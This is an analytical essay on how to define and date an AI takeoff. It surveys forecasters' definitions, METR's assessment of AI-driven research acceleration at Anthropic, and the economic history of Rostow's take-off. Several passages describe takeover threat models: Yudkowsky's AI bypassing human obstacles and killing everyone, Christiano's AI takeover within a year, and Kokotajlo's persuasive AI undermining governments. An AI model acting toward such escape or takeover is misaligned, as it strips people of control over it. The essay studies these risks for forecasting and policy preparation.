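The dates cover well over a year, but they reflect a disagreement about the future rather than the definition. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks an SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He and the group can disagree about this productively because they have the same milestone in mind, whereas Garfinkel and Martin had no shared milestone in 2020.

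A milestone for AI research also avoids much of Garfinkel's objection, because an SAR doesn't need to be good at unrelated tasks such as writing novels. Part of the objection remains, though, since research includes writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and AI may master these at very different times. Zvi notes that many people see research taste as the main thing AI still lacks. If they are right, an Automated Coder could arrive well before an SAR, and dating the takeoff from the Automated Coder would include a period when human judgement still determined the pace of research.

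Forecasters can disagree about how long that period will be. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) broadly agreed with Lifland, but expected an Automated Coder a little sooner and TED-AI a little later, and so a longer gap between them. He said his views were not very stable.

Even a well-chosen milestone resolves only part of Garfinkel's doubt. It can give a takeoff an exact start, but if progress continued at the same pace after the first SAR, the period after that date would be no different from the period before. The forecasters think the period will be distinct because they expect an SAR to speed up research a great deal, but the definition of an SAR doesn't guarantee that it will.

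### World output as a test

Christiano's test uses only figures for the world economy, so it doesn't require judging what AI can do. A takeoff is slow if a four-year doubling of output comes before the first one-year doubling. The test measures speed, and Christiano didn't say that the takeoff starts with either doubling.

Suppose an economy that has long grown by 3% a year grows by 5%, 8%, 12%, 17%, 22%, 27%, 40%, 60% and finally 100% in successive years. Output doubles over years 3 to 6 before doubling in year 9 alone, so the takeoff is slow. But one economist could date its start to year 1, when growth first rose above its usual rate, another to year 3, when the four-year doubling began, and a third to year 9. They would all agree that the takeoff was slow, even though their start dates differ by up to eight years.

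A slow takeoff can also have an obvious start. If growth jumped from 3% to 19% and stayed there for four years, output would double and everyone would notice the jump. So the result of Christiano's test is weak evidence of whether the takeoff had a clear beginning.

Revenue from AI is easier to measure than AI's effect on the whole economy, but the threshold is similarly unclear. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing roughly 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group admits it is unclear how much revenue would count as AGI. A threshold of $10 trillion would be reached about 20 months earlier.

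### Could a takeoff happen before output speeds up?

Yudkowsky thought that world output might grow normally until it was too late, because new technology has to get past regulators and other obstacles before it affects the economy. In his example, scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and most of the delay came from bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI became powerful enough to bypass such obstacles, and then everyone to die within seconds. On this view, there would be no period of very rapid growth that people could live through and measure.

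Christiano's test can still classify this scenario. Yudkowsky said that if an AI's use of the whole solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling, he would be happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander similarly thinks the measure would probably work if someone could put a dollar value on the technologies an AI created for its own purposes after wiping out humanity. But no economist would be alive to do that, so the test would classify the takeoff correctly without giving anyone a warning.

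The two sides do make different predictions about the years beforehand. Christiano expected weaker AI to have large economic effects first, and Yudkowsky expected much smaller ones. The revenue figures fit Christiano's view somewhat better. But $20 billion is about 0.02% of the world economy, which is roughly $100 trillion, so this is a long way from a four-year doubling.

Kokotajlo objected to output for a different reason. He cares most about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both the point of no return and faster economic growth, but the two might require different capabilities and take different amounts of time to follow. Influencing a government might be easier for an AI than building factories all over the world. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could be worth it to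 a political faction but far too expensive to replace ordinary workers.

Kokotajlo gave a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and on the estimates he used, growth in world output picked up around 1850. So for many conquered peoples, the point of no return came well before output accelerated. He warned against relying heavily on the comparison, since other cases probably point the other way.

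He also described cases in which output would give the wrong impression. In one, useful inventions take several years to spread through the economy. Everyone can see AI advancing and its dangers are widely discussed, but growth stays near 3% until the inventions all arrive at once, then jumps to 300%. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, although people had years of warning. In another, a government builds an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking. It is too expensive to transform the economy quickly but clever enough to neutralise its opponents, so output can double slowly at first even though people lost control early.

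These examples are stronger objections to using output to measure danger than to using it to measure economic change. Statisticians also estimate output regularly, and people who disagree about AI can mostly accept the figures. But nobody publishes figures for Kokotajlo's alternative, the point of no return, which he thought would probably be an extended period in which people gradually lost influence.

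Kokotajlo's own definition of a slow takeoff depends on conditions in the "crucial period" before the first major potential point of no return. A takeoff is slower to the extent that smaller failures give warning, the most important AI systems differ from one another, more people worry about the risks, many projects stay near the front, and the world has already become strange. These conditions cover much of what people want to know about a takeoff, but Kokotajlo fixed only the end of the crucial period, so someone studying it would have to decide how far back to look.

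Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring once AI had automated all the intellectual work of science. On the fast view, AI becomes far more intelligent within months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI also needs to automate factories and laboratories, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff by this measure, and at most a modest speedup.

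This makes the size of the disagreement clear and shows what people outside AI companies would experience. But it would be a late sign of the start. Cotra notes that AI's cognitive abilities could rise rapidly and smoothly for several years before the inventions appeared.

The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Start | End | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI reaches the human baseline | Strong superintelligence | Which skills have to reach the baseline |
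| Garfinkel's concession | AI systems together can do everything people can | None given | Earlier years in which many systems already seem superintelligent |
| Davidson | AI can do 20% of jobs by value | AI can do 100% | AI that speeds up AI research but can do few other jobs |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | AI's contribution to research before then |
| Christiano | None given | None given; the first one-year doubling of output settles the speed | Changes that don't affect output in time |
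| Kokotajlo's crucial period | None given | First major potential point of no return | How far back the period goes |

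## Has a takeoff already started, and why do people disagree?

In June 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". Fifteen months later, after AI had become far more capable, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the evidence didn't point to an explosion any time soon. Both men accept that AI already helps to improve AI, but they disagree about how strong the effect is and how strong it has to be to count as a takeoff.

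### What people mean when they say it has begun

Altman's main evidence was that researchers were already using AI tools to find new ideas and build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code with no human help. By this standard, a takeoff begins as soon as AI contributes something to AI research. Altman's claim is then true for June 2025, but it would also have been true years earlier. Ord's examples of AI improving AI go back to 2016, and one of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar point about chip engineers and their computers in 2008.

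Altman may have meant something stronger. In the same sentence he wrote that we were "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing can return. This suggests that AI progress had become impossible to stop, which is different from a takeoff having started, because people could start one and still be able to halt it. He also thought that the least likely part of the work was over, because the hard-won insights behind systems such as GPT-4 would carry AI a long way. That would date the start to a scientific discovery. He didn't choose between these criteria, and he described the process as "one smooth curve", so he probably didn't think it had an exact start.

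Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that RSI was starting to happen across the industry. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the first concern Amodei named was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. If RSI was only starting then, he must have meant more than the help Altman had described fifteen months earlier.

Whether Anthropic is close to recursive self-improvement (RSI) depends on the definition, as two accounts of METR's November 2026 report on the company show. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, defines RSI as a process in which each model does more of the research, so the next one arrives sooner. She thinks Anthropic might be on the verge of it. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, defines RSI as an AI designing and developing its own successor with no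 human involvement. Anthropic is much further from that, because people still direct its research and mostly use AI as an assistant.

Zvi accepts that RSI doesn't start at a single moment, but he thinks it is still useful to talk about a point when it has clearly begun in earnest. By then, people would be increasingly out of the loop, and progress would be speeding up in a way we should expect to continue through at least what used to be many years' worth of progress. This is closer to what most people fear from a takeoff, but it makes the start depend partly on a forecast. Two people could therefore agree about everything AI has done so far and still disagree about whether RSI has begun.

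### What Anthropic has measured about itself

Anthropic has published more figures than most companies on how much AI contributes to its work. It says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. (Code is "merged" when engineers add it to the company's shared software.)

Claude's share of the code has risen sharply, but that share doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 80 of those lines, its share is 80% and output hasn't changed. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, its share is also 80%, but output has risen fivefold.

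Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines of code doesn't account for their quality.

Anthropic's chart of code per engineer is roughly flat from 2021 to 2024. It begins to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself instead of suggesting code for an engineer to copy and paste, and steepens in 2026, when models began to work by themselves for longer. Each increase in slope was plausibly caused by a change in how AI takes part in building AI, so someone could use the chart to make a good case that a takeoff began in either year.

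Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". It put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervise the work that Claude "leads". Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they might overrate the contributions of similar models, though this bias would have had to grow enormously in six months to explain the whole rise.

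Even if the 26% is accurate, it implies a fairly modest speedup by itself. If Claude finished those tasks instantly and everything else took the same time as before, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger effect would have to come from Claude helping with the tasks that people still lead.

The trend may matter more than the current level. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. But this assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to hand over than the ones Claude already leads, and companies usually automate the easier work first.

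### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Better evidence comes from outside the company. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work. They held roughly fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

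METR had reasons to expect little acceleration. New ideas tend to get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a large speedup would probably require some other input to grow very fast. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and they disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the evidence.

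The main public evidence on whether a takeoff has started comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Bot Mutiny notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other ways. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR thinks this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

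The estimated speedup is the recent rate divided by the earlier one, so it depends equally on both. If Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was a third higher than METR's figure, the speedup falls from 1.9 to about 1.4 without any change in the recent data. METR lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

The recent rate also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's estimates had been lower, at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR attributes the gap between 1.7 and its own estimate of 1.9 to the newer models it included. The sequence 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 therefore doesn't measure how quickly progress was speeding up during the autumn.

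The index may also be a poor guide to work in general, because it mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check. But METR says that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in AI's practical effects, and that some growth rates seem to have risen again recently. It's unclear which of these errors is larger.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that withholding the evidence also makes METR's work harder to check. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would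 be ideal.

### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, although it considers this number very uncertain.

On a simple reading, if Anthropic has doubled its pace, it has gained speed equal to its old pace, and AI supplied 0.8 of that gain. Without AI, it would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the overall speedup is only 1.4 times, the same calculation gives about 1.3. Both are large effects for a tool that people mostly use as an assistant, but they would mean quite different things for the near future.

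The cause also seems to have changed. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have set off the speedup but could not explain why it has lasted so long.

This makes it hard to use the October 2025 bend as the start of a takeoff. If something other than AI caused the first part of the acceleration, AI became the main cause later, and the curve may not have changed when it did. Progress could have continued at the same doubled pace while one cause faded and the other grew. METR's evidence fits graded RSI, but something else may have caused the bend.

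Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

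A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. If slightly more than half of the work that sets Anthropic's pace goes twelve times as fast and the rest goes no faster, the whole takes half as long. Writing an experiment's code faster, for example, doesn't shorten the time the experiment has to run on scarce chips.

People may also be judging how much faster AI makes their work, when what matters is how much more valuable it makes it. METR (2026) asked AI users about the two separately in a May 2026 survey. The answers can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. An engineer who now makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but the other nine may be of little use.

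### Has the pace doubled, or is it still climbing?

A doubled pace would be a remarkable change but not an explosion. If Anthropic had made two years of ordinary progress in the past year, continuing at that pace would bring four more years of ordinary progress over the next two years. Doubling the pace again each year would bring twelve. Both futures follow the same past, so we couldn't tell which to expect even if we measured the speedup so far perfectly.

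Naam is mainly sceptical about the second future. He asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, and estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. This puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the point at which a loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation gave just under 0.6, although their other method gave a much lower figure.

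One of his reasons is that research keeps getting harder, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. If the next improvement takes twice as much work each year, and AI doubles the work a company can do each year, progress stays steady. AI might eventually do nearly all the research, which would transform how the company works, while the capability curve stayed straight.

More than five weeks before METR's report came out, Naam argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's finding doesn't refute this, since a single doubling of the pace isn't necessarily runaway acceleration, but it makes his view harder to defend in Anthropic's case. METR found no sign of strong diminishing returns, or of limits on ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress within twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed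 several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details.

Naam says he could well be wrong, as many forecasters who underestimated AI have been. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, was agnostic about whether there would be an explosion and wasn't sure how much the question mattered in practice. He expects AI in 2040 to look godlike either way.

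Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's findings. One is that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, and the other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He became much more confident of the first but only moderately more confident of the second. His reasons come from dividing the feedback loop into three links:

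- better AI supplies more research labour;
- more research labour increases the total research effort;
- more research effort produces better AI.

He thinks METR's evidence mostly concerns the link from better AI to more research labour, which now looks much stronger than he had believed. A moderate rise in capability produced a large increase in the useful work AI could do.

Davidson is less sure how much extra labour can achieve without extra computing power. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips, most of them might be left waiting to run experiments. Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled its speed without running into this limit, which Davidson says rules out some strong claims about bottlenecks. But it doesn't rule out a limit at three or five times the old speed, which he had always found more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only in very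 large models, so researchers might need larger training runs to discover them.

Davidson points out that there is reason for concern even if AI has contributed little to research so far. If Anthropic's progress doubled and AI did little to increase the research effort, then each unit of effort must have produced more progress than before. That would make the feedback stronger once AI did contribute a lot. Someone could reply that reinforcement learning provided a temporary supply of easy improvements, in which case the gain might disappear before AI contributed much to research.

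Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted report. METR's estimate, if it is right, strongly supports her title's claim about the present. The extrapolation also requires the acceleration to compound, an assumption that Naam rejects and Davidson considers uncertain.

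Paul Christiano, who had been the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. He has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Zvi reports that Christiano gave three days of talks about the situation and then discussed it with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel.

Christiano could hold this view without giving up his earlier one, since he had always expected gradual improvement to become extremely fast eventually. But the result might count as a fast takeoff by his own test. If AIs took over in 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first. According to Zvi, Christiano said only that a takeover was possible within that time.

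Other forecasters also changed their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought there was only about a 4% chance that benchmark trends and other measures would accelerate as they did. He now says that the intelligence explosion will, unfortunately, happen in 2027 after all, so by his definition it hasn't happened yet. These changes of mind show that the METR report surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Zvi found their surprise odd, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for months. The changes of mind aren't independent evidence, because they largely respond to that one report. Most of the report's evidence still isn't public.

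### Would better data end the disagreement?

Better data could settle some of these questions, such as how much faster Anthropic is progressing, how much of the speedup comes from AI, and whether other companies are seeing the same thing. If Naam and Davidson had all the relevant measurements, their estimates of the loop's strength would probably move closer together.

But data would do little to resolve a dispute between Altman and someone who reserves "takeoff" for fully autonomous research. The criteria people rely on give different answers for the same month:

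| What has to be true | Was it true in November 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI helps people to build better AI (Altman) | Yes, and it had been for years |
| AI greatly speeds up AI research (Cotra) | Probably at Anthropic, less clearly elsewhere |
| The feedback loop can sustain its own acceleration (Naam) | Probably not, though the estimates are very uncertain |
| People are increasingly out of the loop, and acceleration should continue for a long time (Zvi) | It depends on the forecast |
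| AI develops its successor with no human involvement (The Indian Express) | No |

A person can consistently answer yes in one row and no in another. For example, Cotra says only that AI is dramatically accelerating research, so she could agree with Naam that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

Sometimes the disagreement over words concerns a tiny difference in the facts. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions were accurate,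 but a reader of the public version could have concluded that the speedup was well below twofold.

Word choice can also affect what people look for. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. Six months later, METR concluded that such an acceleration had probably happened. Someone waiting for full automation could have seen Anthropic's progress double and still correctly reported that their criterion had not been met.

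People can partly avoid this by saying in advance what evidence would change their minds. Todd did so earlier in 2026, when the evidence was still thin, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend for the length of tasks that models complete half the time, but on or slightly below the trend at an 80% success rate. From Claude Mythos's score on Anthropic's index, Todd calculated that it should manage tasks of about six hours at the 80% rate, which would be six months of progress in two months. He named this as a key result to watch. People can use a test like this without agreeing on a definition of takeoff, as long as they agree on the measurement.

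The equivalent test now is whether Anthropic's pace rises well above double its old rate during 2027. A deliberate slowdown would make the result harder to interpret. In a September essay quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Amodei urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". If Anthropic's curve levels off after that, research may have become harder, as Naam expects, or the company may have chosen to hold back.

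## Is a period without a clear start still a useful idea?

In the 2020 exchange, Garfinkel doubted both that a takeoff would be "very clearly distinct" from the years around it and that it would deserve special attention. He could have been right about either one and wrong about the other.

How clearly a period begins doesn't determine how much it matters. Astronomers can time a solar eclipse to the second, but most people can safely ignore it. Adolescence has no exact beginning or end, yet parents and schools have good reason to treat it differently from the years on either side. AI could resemble either one. If a weak form of recursive self-improvement (RSI) switched on in a single day, the takeoff would have an exact start that nobody needed to care about. If AI's help with research instead grew gradually but became overwhelming within three years, those years would matter enormously even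 though nobody could name the first day.

Martin was therefore right that a takeoff without an exact start could still deserve attention, but this doesn't show that it deserves more attention than any other period. A rocket launch is the most dramatic part of a space mission, but engineers can change very little by then, so they need to pay attention years earlier.

### When vagueness does harm

An ancient puzzle about vague words begins with a heap of a million grains of sand. Taking away one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, so if we repeat that step often enough, we have to call a single grain a heap. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. Timothy Williamson thinks there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being one, although nobody can know it. Others think that "this is a heap" gradually becomes less true. Kit Fine proposed that a vague statement is true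 if it holds on every reasonable way of drawing the line, false if it holds on none, and otherwise neither. They all agree that a million grains are a heap and one grain isn't, and none of them suggests giving up the word.

Fine's approach works well for takeoffs. In the earlier illustration with d = 0.5, the three historians dated the start to 0.68, 1.38 and 1.53. "The takeoff has begun" is false at 0.5 and true at 1.6 by all their tests. Between 0.68 and 1.53 it is a borderline case, and the historians can say so instead of arguing about it.

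The same example shows how vagueness can do harm. The takeoff is over by 1.66, so the borderline period is more than six times as long as the part that everyone would call a takeoff. A government that waited until everyone agreed a takeoff was under way would have almost no time left to act before it ended.

A vague starting point can also encourage delay. Suppose AI progress speeds up by 3% each month. No month gives anyone a much better reason to act than the month before, but progress is about twice as fast after two years and almost six times as fast after five. People can avoid this delay by choosing a somewhat arbitrary line in advance, as they do with the voting age.

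Some of the confusion about takeoff comes from ambiguity rather than vagueness. Altman and The Indian Express applied different criteria, much as two people might use "bank" in different senses, and people can clear up the confusion by saying which criterion they mean.

Having no clear cases is a much more serious problem for a concept than having no exact start. No decade of a steady exponential is a clear case of takeoff, so calling one of them the takeoff would tell us little. Garfinkel's argument from uneven skills raises this worry about AI, and only evidence about how AI develops can settle it.

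### The economists' take-off

Economists had a similar argument in the 1950s and 1960s about "take-off" in economic growth. *Historical growth modelling* quotes the American economic historian W. W. Rostow, who in 1952 defined a take-off as a rise in the volume and productivity of investment that led to a sustained rise in real income per person. Rostow developed the idea in a 1956 article on the "take-off into self-sustained growth". His book *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) made it the third of five stages, between the "preconditions for take-off" and the "drive to maturity".

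Rostow's main test for a take-off was that a country's productive investment rose from 5% or less of national income to more than 10%. He also required at least one fast-growing manufacturing industry, and institutions that would let growth spread. He thought a take-off lasted two or three decades, and he dated Britain's to 1783–1802.

The investment test comes from arithmetic. If an economy needs about £3.50 of new capital to raise its yearly output by £1, investing 5% of income makes output grow by 1.4% a year (5 ÷ 3.5). If the population grows by 1% to 1.5% a year, income per person hardly rises. Investing 10% makes output grow by 2.9% a year and income per person by 1.4% to 1.9%. So if the investment share doubled during a take-off, the growth rate should have roughly doubled too.

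Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, checked Rostow's account of the take-off against data in *Notes on the Take-Off* (1963). He regretted that Rostow hadn't spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from the traditional kind. He thought a stage should have testable features, in a combination unique to that stage, and that it should be clear how one stage leads to the next. He found the line between the take-off and its preconditions blurred. In the countries with usable figures, he found neither the doubling of investment within Rostow's dates nor the jump in growth that should have come with it.

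Later estimates made Britain's growth look more gradual as well. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output grew about 2.1% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 3.1% a year from 1801 to 1831. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts estimated about 1.3% and 2.0% for the same periods. He put investment at roughly 6% of national income in 1760, 8% in 1801 and 12% in 1831, so Britain passed Rostow's 10% mark only after its take-off had supposedly ended.

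A gradual rise in national growth can hide much faster change in a few places. Suppose new industries such as cotton make up 2% of output and grow by 10% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. Total growth rises smoothly from about 1.2% to 1.9% after twenty years, when the new industries make up a tenth of output, even though no industry's growth rate has changed. A mill owner in south Lancashire could have noticed a revolution long before it showed up in national output. Historians also disagree about whether to measure Lancashire, England, Great Britain or the United Kingdom.

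### What survived of it

Historians largely gave up Rostow's dated stage, but most kept the Industrial Revolution as a period. Kuznets himself treated modern economic growth as a distinct epoch beginning in the late eighteenth century. He identified it by a combination of changes, including sustained growth in income per person, the movement of workers into industry and cities, and a growing stock of useful scientific knowledge. These changes began at different times, but we can see that Britain in 1850 was very different from Britain in 1750 without knowing exactly when each one started.

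Some economists also still use stages. *The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited*, on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website, starts from Rostow's scheme and proposes a new theory of why some countries grow faster than others.

The precedent is encouraging for people who want to keep "AI takeoff" without a start date, but the two cases differ. Kuznets wrote roughly 160 years after Rostow's dates for Britain, and nothing in Britain depended on an earlier answer. People want to recognise an AI takeoff while they can still influence it. Rostow's critics could also compare many countries, whereas AI has one history, in which a few companies copy each other's methods.

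It is also hard to say how well any single curve describes the economic record. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel said he would be very surprised if a model with one variable, some noise and a few stable parameters could describe ten thousand years of economic change. He thought we might simply be very ignorant. His caution applies to AI forecasts too, but not knowing the shape of the curve is no reason to expect an uneventful future.

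Martin's position doesn't require a new stage of growth. In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, he used "discontinuous" only for a switch to a new mode of growth. A single hyperbolic trend could be "continuous, but fast", with no starting date like Rostow's 1783.

### Is time worth more during a takeoff?

One reason to distinguish a takeoff from the years before it is that time may be more valuable during the takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents this argument as a charitable reading of OpenAI's strategy, although its two authors don't work at OpenAI and don't fully accept the argument. During a slow takeoff, safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems. Governments, which often respond to technology that already exists, would have a better idea of what to regulate. Ordinary people would get used to living with AI.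 It could therefore be worth giving up some time before AGI to have a longer takeoff.

The exchange depends on an overhang, such as a large supply of chips that nobody is yet using to train AI. If a moratorium stopped large training runs while factories kept making chips, the first company to resume could train a much bigger model at once. Progress might then jump instead of rising gradually.

One reader of the essay guessed that a pause would gain six months at the current level of AI and lose three months at a higher level. The pause would then be worthwhile only if a month now is worth more than half as much as a month later. Another reader thought that time during a takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. If both guesses are right, the six months gained are worth only 0.6 of a later month, which is less than the three months lost.

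However, companies may not be able to make this trade. A third reader objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so nobody can choose a slow takeoff. Some safety research also has to start before the takeoff does. If a takeoff lasts N years and the research takes N + 1 years, starting when the takeoff begins is too late, even if N is large. Hiring more researchers might not help much, because a new idea can take years to win acceptance.

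The argument contrasts time "before" and "during" a takeoff, but it requires only that a month become more valuable as AI improves. That can happen gradually, without a sharp line between the two periods. The value must also fall eventually, since a month is worth very little once people can no longer affect what happens.

The philosopher William MacAskill also argues that people's influence over the outcome depends on how fast and how concentrated the transition is. If a single project went from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few months, a few dozen people might make decisions that affected everyone for a very long time. If hundreds of companies took thirty years to get there, each decision would probably matter less, and people would have more chances to correct mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill co-wrote, predicts that AI that can replace human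 researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Someone deciding whether to spend money on AI safety now or save it for later should care much more about speed and concentration than about the exact day a takeoff starts.

### Preparing before it begins

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that governments need to prepare before an intelligence explosion starts. It uses the term in its usual sense, for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper was co-published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and its many authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

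They think an intelligence explosion is possible but uncertain. They warn that once one begins, "the window for action may close", because AI would improve faster than governments normally make policy. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up.

The supporting calculation begins when AI has fully automated AI research. The efficiency of AI software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as today. By the same equation, progress reaches twice today's pace after about nine and a half months and five times after about fifteen. If one person used "intelligence explosion" to mean a fivefold speedup and another used it to mean a tenfold one, their start dates would be only about two months apart. A government that needed three years to pass a law would be far too late under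 either definition.

The calculation leaves out possible shortages of chips and data, and it averages estimates from three areas of AI research. In two of those areas, the plausible range includes returns too low to sustain an acceleration. The calculation is therefore a stronger reason to prepare for an acceleration than to predict a particular date.

Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report data that would help governments detect the onset of an intelligence explosion. In a note on the word "onset", they say that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is tricky and leave it to future work. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research group Forethought, also does not give a specific definition, and calls the required speed "fairly arbitrary".

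Most of the proposed preparations don't depend on an exact definition. Governments could write emergency plans, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, and develop ways to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement. Chan and colleagues want them to do this in advance and put the plans into effect as evidence appears. In July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop where experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was. The workshop report also concluded that the possibility warrants preparation now.

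Acting early also carries risks. Slower progress would delay medical treatments and other benefits. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could misuse its new powers to slow every company except one it favoured.

### The last chance to act

Kokotajlo thinks people should plan around the point of no return, when they lose most of their influence over the risk from AI. In a 2020 essay, he argued that this point could come years before an AI takeover, or before other conventional milestones. For example, without being superintelligent, an AI that was very good at persuasion could damage public debate so badly that governments could no longer agree on safety measures.

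This changes when people need to start preparing. Suppose a takeoff becomes visible in 2031, the point of no return comes in 2029, and countries need three years to negotiate a treaty. They would have to start negotiating by 2026. That deadline doesn't depend on the date of the takeoff, and a government that waited to see the takeoff would start five years late.

But the point of no return is no easier to date than a takeoff, and it can come at different times for different options. A company can keep a trained model secret until the day it publishes the model or somebody steals it, while the chance to pass a law may fade over several years.

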